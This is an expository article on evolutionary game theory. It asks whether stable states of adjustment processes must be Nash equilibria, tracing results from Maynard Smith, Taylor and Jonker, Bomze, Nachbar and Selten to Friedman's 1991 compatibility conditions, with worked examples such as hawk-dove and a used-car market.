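# Must evolutionary equilibria be Nash equilibria? Friedman's 1991 theorem and evolutionary stability in several populations

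## Populations, payoffs and three kinds of equilibrium

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet repeatedly, earn payoffs that depend on what the others do, and gradually shift towards behaviour with higher payoffs. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, with payoffs standing for reproductive success. Economists later applied it to buyers and sellers, firms and workers, and commuters choosing between roads, where behaviour spreads through imitation and learning instead of births and deaths. In either setting, if a population has settled into a pattern of behaviour and returns to it after any small shock, must each member be doing as well as possible, given what everyone else does?

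A state in which every member does as well as it can, given what the others do, is a Nash equilibrium, the central solution concept of game theory. In *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, the economist Daniel Friedman (1991) argued that evolutionary stability implies Nash equilibrium for wide classes of adjustment processes and any number of interacting populations. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, a 2025 paper, repeats the claim as generally known, though only for "most" processes. How much that qualification matters depends on the exact definitions.

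### States and payoffs

In Friedman's model, members of each of K populations choose from that population's own finite list of strategies. In his running example, buyers of used cars either inspect or don't, sellers either deal honestly or cheat, and no buyer can adopt a seller's strategy.

For each population k, let sᵏ be the list of shares of that population using each strategy. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The possible lists form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A population state s = (s¹, …, sᴷ) combines one list for each population, so the set of all states is a product of K simplices. For the used-car market, this set is a square in which each point gives the share p of buyers who inspect and the share q of sellers who are honest. If sellers had a third strategy, the square would become a triangular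 prism. Friedman gives every population the same number of strategies to keep the notation simple. The economist William Sandholm (2009) lets the number differ in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, which changes nothing of substance.

The fitness function gives the payoff fᵏ(i, s) of each strategy i in each population k at each state s. In the used-car market, a buyer who inspects earns 3 from an honest seller and 2 from a cheat, for an average of q + 2. A buyer who doesn't inspect earns 4 from an honest seller and 1 from a cheat, for an average of 3q + 1. Sellers average 3 − p if they are honest and 4 − 3p if they cheat. Payoffs depend only on the current shares, not on who uses a strategy or what happened earlier, so the model leaves out reputation and long relationships. Friedman adds two technical assumptions. Someone who randomises earns the weighted average of what the component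 strategies earn. Payoffs also vary smoothly with the state, so a strategy with a clear advantage at one state keeps it at all nearby states.

### Nash equilibrium

A state is a Nash equilibrium if, in every population, no available strategy earns more than the strategies in use. In symbols, whenever strategy i has a positive share in population k, fᵏ(i, s) ≥ fᵏ(j, s) for every strategy j available to population k. All strategies in use within a population therefore earn the same amount. Payoffs are compared only within a population, so sellers may earn ten times what buyers earn at a Nash equilibrium.

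The used-car market has exactly one such state, p = q = ½. There, buyers earn 2.5 whether or not they inspect, and sellers earn 2.5 whether or not they cheat.

In a strict Nash equilibrium, every alternative earns strictly less. Each population must then use a single pure strategy, because two strategies in use at a Nash equilibrium earn the same. Strict equilibria are the easy cases for any theory of stability, but some games, including the used-car market, have none. Ordinary Nash equilibria always exist when payoffs are continuous, as Sandholm notes in his 2009 book.

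### Rest points and stability

Nothing so far describes how a population changes over time. To say that a population returns to a state, we need an adjustment process, which is a rule F that gives the direction and speed of change at every state, ds/dt = F(s). A rest point is a state that the process leaves unchanged, F(s) = 0. Being a rest point is a weak property because the state may be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip.

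Two stronger properties distinguish a marble at the bottom of a bowl from a pencil balanced on its tip. Sandholm's *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2014) gives the standard definitions. A rest point is Lyapunov stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close. More precisely, for every neighbourhood A of the point there is a neighbourhood B such that every path starting in B stays in A. A rest point is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and all paths that start close enough converge to it. If every nearby path circles a point forever at a constant distance, the point is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

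Friedman uses "evolutionary equilibrium" to mean an asymptotically stable rest point of a given adjustment process. In his written definition he spells out only convergence, which is slightly weaker than asymptotic stability. For example, suppose a circle has one rest point and all other motion on it runs clockwise. A path that starts just clockwise of the rest point returns to it only after a full lap, so the point attracts every path but is not Lyapunov stable. Since Friedman also uses the words "locally asymptotically stable", the natural reading is the standard one, which requires both convergence and Lyapunov stability.

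The small shocks in these definitions include the arrival of strategies that nobody was using. A state is therefore not an evolutionary equilibrium if paths return to it after a shock only when some strategy stays absent.

### Resistance to invasion

Biologists defined stability differently, without reference to paths. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. The definition applies to one large population whose members meet in random pairs. Strategy x, which may be mixed, earns payoff u(x, y) against strategy y. Everyone plays x until a small fraction ε of mutants arrives, all playing some other strategy y. Strategy x is an ESS if, for every such y, residents earn more than mutants when ε is small enough.

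A resident's lead over a mutant is then

(1 − ε)[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε[u(x, y) − u(y, y)].

When ε is tiny, the first bracket decides the sign unless it is zero. This yields the usual two-part condition:

- u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every y, and
- if u(x, x) = u(y, x) for some y other than x, then u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The first part is the Nash condition. The second requires that mutants who do as well as residents against residents do worse than residents against mutants. Every ESS of a single population is therefore a Nash equilibrium by definition, whatever the adjustment process. There is more than one way to extend the condition to several populations, and the extensions are not equivalent.

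### The replicator equation

The best-known adjustment process is the replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 and which Friedman calls Malthusian. For one population, with sᵢ the share that uses strategy i, fᵢ(s) its payoff and f̄(s) the population's average payoff, the equation is

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ [fᵢ(s) − f̄(s)].

A strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the average payoff. With several populations, the same equation holds in each, using that population's own average.

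In the biological derivation, the number of individuals using strategy i grows at rate fᵢ and the whole population grows at rate f̄, so the strategy's share sᵢ grows at rate fᵢ − f̄. Imitation gives the same equation, as Sandholm (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Suppose each member occasionally observes another at random and copies that member's strategy only if its payoff is higher, with a probability proportional to the difference. Users of i and users of j meet in proportion to sᵢsⱼ, so the net flow from j to i is sᵢsⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Summing over all j gives the replicator equation.

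In both stories, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be, because no one is playing it who could reproduce or be copied.

### Hawks and doves in one population

In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove displays and gives way to a hawk. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 4, two hawks have an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each, and two doves have an expected payoff of 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Sandholm's 2014 chapter uses these numbers.

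| Own strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let h be the share of hawks in a single population whose members meet at random. Hawks earn −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and doves earn 1 − h, so the hawks' advantage is 1 − 2h, which is zero at h = ½.

Hawks, doves and any mixture of the two all earn ½ in that state, so it is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. Everyone would do better if all were doves, earning 1 each, but the all-dove state is not Nash because a lone hawk would earn 2. The all-hawk state is not Nash either, because a lone dove would earn 0 while the hawks earn −1.

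The ESS test needs its second part, since every mutant does exactly as well as the residents against residents. Take a mutant that plays hawk with probability y. A resident, who plays hawk half the time, outscores it in meetings with mutants by

u(½, y) − u(y, y) = (½ − y)(1 − 2y) = 2(½ − y)²,

which is positive for every y other than ½. Pure hawks, for instance, earn −1 against one another, while residents earn −½ against them. If pure hawks make up a tenth of the population, residents average 0.40 and the invaders 0.35.

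For the dynamic test, the replicator equation becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

The right-hand side is positive when h lies between 0 and ½ and negative when it lies between ½ and 1. The share of hawks therefore moves towards one half from any mixed starting point and never overshoots. This gives both Lyapunov stability and convergence, so the half-and-half state is an evolutionary equilibrium. Close to one half, a deviation shrinks at a rate of about ½ per unit of time, so about 37 per cent remains after two units. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, point out that the argument uses only the sign of the hawks' advantage, so it applies to any continuous-time process in which the strategy with the higher payoff gains share.

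The equation also has rest points at h = 0 and h = 1, but neither is a Nash equilibrium. A population of doves stays unchanged only because there are no hawks to breed or to imitate. If one in a thousand were a hawk, the share of hawks would grow. So the claim that evolution leads to Nash equilibrium is false for rest points in general and could hold only for stable ones.

The converse also fails. Consider a coordination game in which each player earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. When two thirds of the population play A, both strategies earn ⅔, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. But if slightly more than two thirds play A, A earns more than B, and the share playing A grows toward 1.

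### One population or two

In hawk-dove, each additional hawk lowers the payoff to hawks, and this balances the population. This is an own-population effect, meaning that a strategy's payoff depends on what members of the same population do. When a single population plays itself, every strategic effect is an own-population effect.

If the animals are split into two populations and members of each meet only members of the other, the payoff table is unchanged, but an extra hawk in one population lowers the payoff to hawks in the other and doesn't affect payoffs in its own. This removes the feedback that returned a single population to one half, so the mixed state is no longer stable under the replicator dynamic. The Nash equilibria change too. As Sandholm observes in the 2009 book, random matching within one population yields only the symmetric equilibria of the underlying two-player game,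 where both players use the same strategy. Matching between two populations yields all of the game's equilibria, including those in which one side plays hawk and the other dove.

Which model fits depends on who meets whom. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, borrow an example from the economist George Mailath, in which traders bargain either with people from their own village or with visitors. They also treat the cases in between. If κ is the weight on meetings with the other population, and x and y are the hawk shares in the home population and the other population, then the hawks' advantage in the home population, with the payoffs above, is 1 − 2[(1 − κ)x + κy]. The case κ = 0 is one population playing itself, and κ = 1 is two populations that play only each other.

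Own-population effects can also arise when members of a population never meet in pairs. Friedman suggests that in the used-car market, widespread inspection might keep sellers busy and so make other buyers worse off. Similarly, commuters from one town slow each other down on a shared road.

### Tests on payoffs and tests on motion

Nash equilibrium and ESS are static tests that require only the fitness function. Evolutionary equilibrium is a dynamic test that also requires an adjustment process, so the same state of a game may pass under one process and fail under another. The static tests are much easier to carry out. Sandholm's 2007 survey describes the ESS as an attempt to capture natural selection, a dynamic process, in a static definition, and argues that explicitly dynamic models are more convincing.

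In one population with random pairwise matching, every ESS is an evolutionary equilibrium under the replicator dynamic, every evolutionary equilibrium is Nash, and every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. None of the converses holds. The link from ESS to dynamic stability seems odd, because the original ESS describes a population in which everyone randomises in the same way, whereas the replicator equation describes one in which different members play different pure strategies. In hawk-dove, a population whose members each toss a coin to choose between hawk and dove has the same average behaviour as one split evenly between hawks and doves, which is why many writers speak of an evolutionarily stable state as well as a strategy.

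Other authors use "evolutionary equilibrium" more loosely than Friedman, sometimes for any ESS and sometimes for whatever outcome an evolutionary model settles on. Conversely, some authors, especially in applied work, use "ESS" for what Friedman calls an evolutionary equilibrium. *An evolutionary game theory analysis on the environmental impact*, a 2025 paper about the discharge of wastewater from Fukushima, lists nine rest points of a three-party replicator system and excludes the mixed one on the grounds that an ESS of an asymmetric game must be pure. To decide which of the other eight are ESSs, it linearises the equations and examines the eigenvalues, which is a test for evolutionary equilibrium in Friedman's sense.

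## What was known before 1991

Animals with dangerous weapons often settle disputes by display. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the biologist Maynard Smith extended arguments from his paper with Price to show that such restraint can evolve through selection among individuals. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology to Richard Lewontin in 1961, and the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to a chapter that Maynard Smith published in 1972, a year before his better-known paper with Price.

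These early works tested strategies by comparing payoffs. Some biologists also simulated populations away from an ESS, but there was no general account of how such populations would change.

### From ESS to stable motion

The mathematicians Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, asked whether an ESS is stable under their replicator dynamic. They proved that it is, provided that it is "regular", which requires two things:

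- Every unused strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use.
- If aᵢⱼ is the effect of strategy j's share on strategy i's payoff, then Σ zᵢaᵢⱼzⱼ < 0 for every shift z of shares among the strategies in use. In other words, the strategies that gain share lose ground in payoff.

Small deviations from a regular ESS die out exponentially. Taylor and Jonker argued that considering only regular ESSs loses little generality, since an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs makes every ESS regular.

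A year later Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, showed that the restriction is unnecessary when payoffs are linear, as they are when individuals meet in random pairs. They noted that Christopher Zeeman already had an unpublished proof. Their own proof is short enough to give here.

Let x be an ESS and s a nearby state. We can write s as a mixture of x, with weight 1 − ε, and some other strategy y, with weight ε. Since x resists invasion by y, u(x, s) > u(y, s). The population average u(s, s) is a weighted average of these two payoffs, so

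u(x, s) > u(s, s).

A player of the ESS therefore earns more than the average at every state close to x. (With linear payoffs, one threshold for ε works against every y, so "close" describes a true neighbourhood.) Now consider the product

V(s) = s₁^x₁ · s₂^x₂ · … · sₙ^xₙ,

which is largest when s = x. Each share sᵢ grows at rate fᵢ(s) − f̄(s), so V grows at rate

Σ xᵢ[fᵢ(s) − f̄(s)] = u(x, s) − u(s, s) > 0.

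V rises along every nearby path toward its peak at x, so x is asymptotically stable. In the hawk-dove game, V is the square root of h(1 − h) and its growth rate is ½(1 − 2h)², which is zero only at one half. Mathematicians call a function like V, which moves in one direction along every path, a Lyapunov function.

Taylor and Jonker's stability theorem depends on continuous time. They give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and slightly below zero for each player in a tie. Equal shares of the three strategies are an ESS, and in continuous time the population spirals in towards them. But if generations are separate, the population moves in jumps. Each jump follows the direction of a curved path and lands outside it, and this overshoot is enough that the equal shares are no longer stable.

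The converse is false even in continuous time, as Taylor and Jonker showed with a game of three strategies. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund give another example, with four strategies arranged in a circle. Each earns 1 against its predecessor and nothing otherwise. If all four are present at the start, their shares converge to one quarter each. But a mutant that splits its play equally between two neighbouring strategies earns ¼ against the residents and ¼ against itself. The residents also earn ¼ against both, so the mutant ties with them and the state is not an ESS. V still never falls. It can stop rising for a moment at other states, but no path stays there.

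### Why a stable state must be Nash

An ESS is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Every stable state must be a Nash equilibrium, a result that Jörgen Weibull credits to Immanuel Bomze (1986) in his textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995).

Suppose a rest point s* of the replicator dynamic is not a Nash equilibrium. All strategies in use at s* earn the population average, because otherwise their shares would be changing. Since s* is not Nash, some strategy j earns more than the average, so j must be unused.

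Payoffs vary continuously with the state. There is therefore a neighbourhood U of s* and a number d > 0 such that j beats the average by at least d throughout U. Now introduce j with a tiny share η. While the population stays in U, the share of j grows at rate d or faster, so after time t it is at least

η · e^(dt).

No share can exceed 1, so the path must leave U by time ln(1/η)/d. A smaller η delays the exit but cannot prevent it, so paths that start arbitrarily close to s* leave U, and s* is not Lyapunov stable.

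A prisoner's dilemma shows the argument at work. Suppose that two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. If q is the share of defectors, they earn 5 − 4q and cooperators earn 3 − 3q. The replicator equation is then

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − q).

A population of cooperators is a rest point in which everyone earns 3. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a lone defector would earn 5. Defectors become the majority after about 3.7 units of time if they start as one in a thousand, and after about 7.1 if they start as one in a million. Eventually everyone defects and earns 1. This state is a strict Nash equilibrium and asymptotically stable, even though everyone earns less than when all cooperated.

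The proof does not use convergence, so Lyapunov stability is enough to make a rest point a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also applies to the state of equal shares in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where ties carry no penalty and paths circle that state forever.

The last step in showing that every ESS is a rest point is to show that every Nash equilibrium is one. At a Nash equilibrium every strategy in use earns the average payoff, so every term sᵢ[fᵢ(s) − f̄(s)] is zero. Conversely, a rest point is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy is in use there, because no unused strategy could earn more.

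Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that an unused strategy's payoff minus the average payoff is an eigenvalue of the linearised equation at a rest point. This eigenvalue is the rate at which the strategy would grow if a few individuals adopted it. A rest point is Nash exactly when none of these rates is positive. In the population of cooperators, the rate for defection is 5 − 3 = 2.

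### Where paths end

If a path starts with every strategy present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Weibull credits this result to John Nachbar, whose paper *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games* (1990) studies a class of processes that includes the replicator dynamic. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite Bomze and Nachbar together for what game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, a group of results that includes this one and the stability of strict Nash equilibria.

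To prove Nachbar's result, suppose a path converges to a state that is not Nash. The limit of a path is always a rest point, so some strategy j that is unused there earns more than the average. After some time, the path stays close enough to its limit that j beats the average by at least some d > 0. The share of j is still positive at that time, since the replicator dynamic never eliminates a strategy in finite time. From then on it grows exponentially, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

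Every strategy must be present at the start. Without this condition, a population of pure cooperators would count as converging to itself, although it stays unchanged only because it contains no defectors.

Friedman's written definition omits Lyapunov stability, but under the replicator dynamic this makes no difference to the Nash claim. A state that attracts all nearby paths attracts some that start with every strategy present, so Nachbar's result applies whether or not the state is Lyapunov stable. Convergence without Lyapunov stability can occur under this dynamic. Weibull gives a game with three strategies in which every path that starts with all of them present ends with everyone using strategy 1, although that state is not Lyapunov stable. After a small shock, strategy 3 can invade and spread widely before strategy 2 exploits it and strategy 1 finally displaces strategy 2.

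The folk theorem restricts where a population can come to rest, but none of these results guarantees that it will. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium repels all nearby paths, and each strategy in turn takes over almost the whole population.

### Contests between unlike animals

The chain above describes a single population whose members are interchangeable. In most real contests, however, the opponents differ, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) argued in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. One animal may have more to gain or be the better fighter. The two may also differ in a way that affects neither the stakes nor the likely outcome of a fight, such as which of them found the resource first.

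Their solution was to keep one population but have each strategy specify what an animal will do in each role, such as "fight if you are the owner, give way if you are the intruder". Every animal may be in either role, and the genes that determine its strategy do not determine its role.

This changes the hawk-dove game even when ownership has no effect on payoffs. With the earlier payoffs, if everyone ignores ownership and tosses a coin between hawk and dove, each player averages ½. A few mutants who fight as owners and give way as intruders also average ½ against the coin-tossers. But when two mutants meet, the owner gets 2 and the intruder 0, for an average of 1, whereas a coin-tosser who meets a mutant still averages ½. The mutants therefore spread, and the mixed strategy is no longer an ESS.

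Once the ownership rule is universal, it is an ESS. So is the opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders. Geritz's lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) repeat Maynard Smith's example of this, the social spider *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its hole runs into the web of another, which leaves and displaces a third, and so on.

The opposite rule can be an ESS even if the roles are "stronger" and "weaker", as long as the difference in strength is small. The stronger animal then surrenders without a fight, which seems absurd. With a resource worth 2 and an injury worth −4, Geritz's formulas imply that this rule is an ESS as long as the stronger animal would win fewer than two thirds of fights. Above two thirds, only the rule that favours the stronger animal is an ESS.

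### Selten's theorem

The mixed ESS disappears in other games with distinct roles, as it does in the hawk-dove game. The economist Reinhard Selten proved the general result in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, circulated as a working paper in 1978 and published in 1980. If two opponents always occupy different roles and can condition their behaviour on those roles, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium of the game between the roles.

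Suppose that chance puts one member of each pair in role 1 and the other in role 2, with equal probability. A strategy (x, y) means "play x in role 1 and y in role 2", where x and y may be mixed. Let π₁(x, y) and π₂(x, y) be the payoffs in the two roles when role 1 plays x and role 2 plays y. A mutant (x′, y′) who meets a resident (x, y) earns on average

½π₁(x′, y) + ½π₂(x, y′).

**Every strict Nash equilibrium is an ESS.** If (x, y) is strict, any change of behaviour in either role lowers the payoff in that role. A mutant differs from the residents in at least one role, so it earns less than they do against residents. When mutants are rare, nearly all meetings are with residents, so mutants cannot spread.

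**Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium.** An ESS must do at least as well against itself as any mutant does against it. If a mutant changes only x, the payoffs in role 2 cancel, leaving π₁(x′, y) ≤ π₁(x, y) for every x′. The same argument for a mutant who changes only y gives the matching inequality for role 2.

**The Nash equilibrium must be strict.** Suppose it isn't. Then in one of the roles, say role 1, there is another best reply x′ with π₁(x′, y) = π₁(x, y). Consider the mutant (x′, y). Against residents it ties, so an ESS would have to beat it in meetings with mutants. In those meetings,

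a resident earns ½π₁(x, y) + ½π₂(x′, y),
a mutant earns ½π₁(x′, y) + ½π₂(x′, y).

These are equal, because the two π₁ terms are equal. Residents have no advantage, so (x, y) is not an ESS.

The mutant survives because its new behaviour, x′, is never played against itself. The mutant plays x′ only in role 1, where its opponent is always in role 2, and mutants and residents behave alike in role 2. In the ordinary hawk-dove game, extra hawks suffer because they meet one another. Here, meeting other mutants puts a mutant at no disadvantage to residents, however common mutants become.

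Since a strict equilibrium uses one pure strategy in each role, the theorem implies that no mixed strategy can be an ESS. Some games therefore have no ESS. If the same people sometimes bought used cars and sometimes sold them, Friedman's used-car market would be one of these games, because its only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Selten's own version also allows animals to have incomplete information about an opponent's role. An ESS must still be pure, provided that the two opponents are never in the same role.

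The theorem assumes that individuals exchange roles. The biologist Alan Grafen objected to conventions that always make the same animals lose. If an animal must win contests to reproduce, a permanent loser gains nothing by respecting the convention, and selection will favour a desperate fight. Averaging over roles also makes little sense for a worker who will never be an employer, or for a predator that will never be prey. Taylor had already proposed a definition of evolutionary stability for two fixed types of player in 1979.

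### Mistakes and the limit ESS

Strictness is especially hard to satisfy in contests with several stages. Two strategies may differ only in how they respond to a move that nobody makes. They then earn the same payoff, so neither can be strict.

For example, suppose that an intruder earns 0 by staying away and loses by entering a territory, whatever the owner does. An owner earns 2 if left alone. If someone enters, the owner earns 1 by yielding and 0 by fighting. Staying away as an intruder and yielding as an owner seems sensible, but it is not an ESS. No one ever enters, so a mutant who would fight as an owner earns just as much.

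Selten (1983), in *Evolutionary Stability in Extensive Two-Person Games*, responded with a weaker concept, the limit ESS. He considered slightly altered games in which players make certain choices with at least a small minimum probability, as if by mistake. A limit ESS is a strategy that ESSs of these altered games approach as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Every ordinary ESS qualifies, since the definition allows the minimum probabilities to be zero.

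In the territory example, suppose intruders enter by mistake once in a hundred contests. Owners who yield now average 1.99 and owners who fight average 1.98. This breaks the tie, so the sensible outcome is a limit ESS.

Allowing for mistakes lets pure strategies of this kind qualify as limit ESSs, but not mixed ones. In the notes to his book *Stability and Perfection of Nash Equilibria*, Eric van Damme (1991) reports a 1989 result by Larry Samuelson: in contests where the opponents' roles always differ, a strategy is a limit ESS exactly when it is a pure perfect equilibrium and no other strategy is equivalent to it in payoffs. A perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that survives some pattern of small mistakes. The mixed equilibrium of the used-car market therefore fails Selten's weaker test as well.

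## Friedman's 1991 theorem and its proof

Biologists single out the replicator dynamic because it follows directly from inheritance. Friedman saw no equally standard equation for economics, where some people drop a strategy when it earns too little, some copy whoever seems to be doing well, and others slowly learn what everyone else is doing. He therefore proved his results for classes of adjustment processes, defined by little more than the requirement that better strategies become more common relative to worse ones.

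### Payoffs and admissible processes

Payoffs in Friedman's model need not be linear in the population state. They are linear when individuals meet in random pairs, as in the used-car market. But on a road, an extra hundred cars may delay drivers by a few seconds at noon and by several minutes at rush hour. Biologists use the term "playing the field" for cases like this, in which a payoff depends on the whole population rather than on one opponent.

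Populations may have different numbers of strategies, because each definition and proof below compares payoffs, or adds up changes, within one population's own list.

An adjustment process F is admissible if it meets three requirements:

- In each population, gains and losses of share cancel out, so the shares continue to add up to one.
- A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.
- F is continuous and piecewise differentiable.

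Friedman notes that Lipschitz continuity is enough to meet the last requirement. F is Lipschitz continuous if its change between any two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This guarantees exactly one path from each starting point. Together with the ban on revival, it also implies that no strategy dies out in finite time, because a strategy's share can shrink no faster than exponentially.

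The ban on reviving unused strategies suits imitation better than learning, since a clever person might think of a strategy that nobody is using. The ban creates many rest points, because nothing can change when each population uses only one strategy, whatever the payoffs. It doesn't make stability easier to achieve, though, because the small shocks in the definition of stability can introduce any strategy.

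### Order and weak compatibility

Friedman gives two precise versions of the idea that better strategies gain on worse ones. Let Fᵢ be the rate at which strategy i gains share in its population, and let fᵢ be its payoff.

A process is order compatible if the strategies in use have the same ranking by gain as by payoff, that is, if Fᵢ > Fⱼ exactly when fᵢ > fⱼ.

A process is weak compatible if Σ fᵢFᵢ > 0 whenever the strategies in use earn different amounts, and if every Fᵢ is zero when they all earn the same. The sum is the inner product of payoffs and changes, and it equals the rate at which the population's average payoff would rise if each strategy's payoff stayed fixed. The actual average may fall, as it does when defectors take over in a prisoner's dilemma.

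In an example population, strategies 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and payoffs of 5, 4 and 0. The table shows tests of four possible directions of change.

| Change in strategies 1, 2, 3 | Σ fᵢFᵢ | Order compatible? | Weak compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −3 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, −0.9 | 4 | No | Yes |
| −1, 2, −1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 1, −2, 1 | −3 | No | No |

The first row shows what Friedman calls the linear dynamic, in which a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use. The second row shows the replicator dynamic, under which strategy 2 gains more than strategy 1 only because more people already use it. In the third row, strategy 1 loses share even though it is the best strategy. Weak compatibility allows this because the people who leave strategy 1 lose only 1 each, while those who leave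 strategy 3 gain 4 each.

Proposition 3.1 states that order compatibility implies weak compatibility. Friedman proves it geometrically, but there is a shorter way. Because the changes add up to zero,

n Σ fᵢFᵢ = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)(Fᵢ − Fⱼ),

where n is the number of strategies in use and the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of them. If gains and payoffs have the same ranking, no term on the right is negative, and every pair with different payoffs contributes a positive one. In the first row of the table the three pairs contribute 1, 25 and 16, which add up to 3 × 14. The changes must add up to zero for this to work. As Friedman points out, the numbers −3, −2 and −1 have the same ranking as 1, 2 and 3, yet the inner product is −10.

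Order compatibility can conflict with continuity when a population has three or more strategies. With payoffs still at 5, 4 and 0, suppose that nobody uses strategy 1 and the other two have equal shares. Strategy 2 must gain share at some positive rate, while strategy 1 stays at zero. If even one person in a million adopts strategy 1, it earns the most, so it must immediately gain share faster than strategy 2. Its rate of change therefore jumps from zero, which is impossible in a continuous dynamic. Friedman acknowledges that his linear dynamic may be discontinuous where strategies disappear.

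### Conditions on growth rates

The difficulty disappears if the ranking applies to growth rates instead. A strategy's growth rate is Gᵢ = Fᵢ/sᵢ, its gain in proportion to its current share. A very rare strategy can have the highest growth rate while its share barely changes. In the example above, the replicator dynamic has growth rates of 2, 1 and −3, which are in the same order as the payoffs.

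Any process that ranks growth rates in this way is weak compatible in the ordinary sense, since

Σ fᵢFᵢ = Σ sᵢsⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)(Gᵢ − Gⱼ),

where the right-hand sum again runs over pairs. For the replicator dynamic the pairs contribute 0.1, 1.5 and 2.4, which add up to the 4 in the table.

Friedman also defines a weak condition for growth rates, Σ fᵢGᵢ > 0, but it is faulty as printed because it ignores how common each strategy is. Suppose one strategy has a share of 0.1 and a payoff of 1, and the other has a share of 0.9 and a payoff of 3. If the first grows at rate 9 and the second shrinks at rate 1, the changes in share cancel out and Σ fᵢGᵢ = 9 − 3 = 6. The process satisfies the condition although the worse strategy is displacing the better one. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs keeps the difference between them the same, but the sum becomes −10 and the process no longer satisfies the condition.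 Weighting each term by the strategy's share fixes the definition, but Σ sᵢfᵢGᵢ equals Σ fᵢFᵢ, so the corrected condition is ordinary weak compatibility. From here on, "weak compatible" refers to changes in share.

### Buyers and sellers

The used-car market has these payoffs, with the buyer's first:

| | Honest seller | Cheating seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Buyer doesn't inspect | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

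If p is the share of buyers who inspect and q the share of sellers who are honest, inspecting beats not inspecting by 1 − 2q, and honesty beats cheating by 2p − 1. The replicator equations are therefore

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)
dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Both right-hand sides are zero only at the centre of the square (p = q = ½) and at its four corners. The centre is the only Nash equilibrium. At every corner, one side would do better by switching. For example, if all buyers inspect and all sellers are honest, a buyer could earn 4 instead of 3 by not inspecting.

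Paths circle the centre. When most buyers inspect, honesty spreads among sellers. Inspection then becomes a waste of effort and declines, cheating returns, and buyers start to inspect again. To show that the loops close, Friedman uses the function

H = p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

The growth rate of H is (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q) + (2p − 1)(1 − 2q) = 0, so H stays constant along every path. H has a single peak at the centre and is zero on the edges of the square, and each level in between is a closed loop. A path that starts anywhere inside the square except the centre therefore repeats the same cycle forever. Near the centre, a full circuit takes about 12.6 units of time. Paths along the edges do not cycle, although Friedman describes every point other than the five rest points as part of a cycle. On an edge, one population uses a single strategy while the other shifts between its two strategies, so the path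 runs from one corner to the next.

The centre is thus Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Under the replicator dynamic, this market has a Nash equilibrium and no evolutionary equilibrium.

Compatibility alone does not determine whether the Nash equilibrium at the centre is stable. Other compatible processes have the same five rest points and the same direction of rotation, but they may spiral inwards or outwards. If we multiply the buyers' speed of adjustment by 1 + ½(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q), buyers adjust a little faster when p is moving towards one half and a little slower when it is moving away. H then grows at rate ½(1 − 2p)²(1 − 2q)², so paths climb towards its peak and the centre becomes an evolutionary equilibrium. If we replace the plus sign with a minus, paths spiral outwards.

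Own-population effects can also stabilise the central equilibrium. Friedman represents them by subtracting small amounts proportional to p and q. If the cost of widespread inspection falls on the buyers who inspect, and honest sellers bear a similar cost, each strategy becomes less attractive as it spreads and the equilibrium becomes stable. A cost that fell equally on all buyers would not affect their choice, and the cycles would continue.

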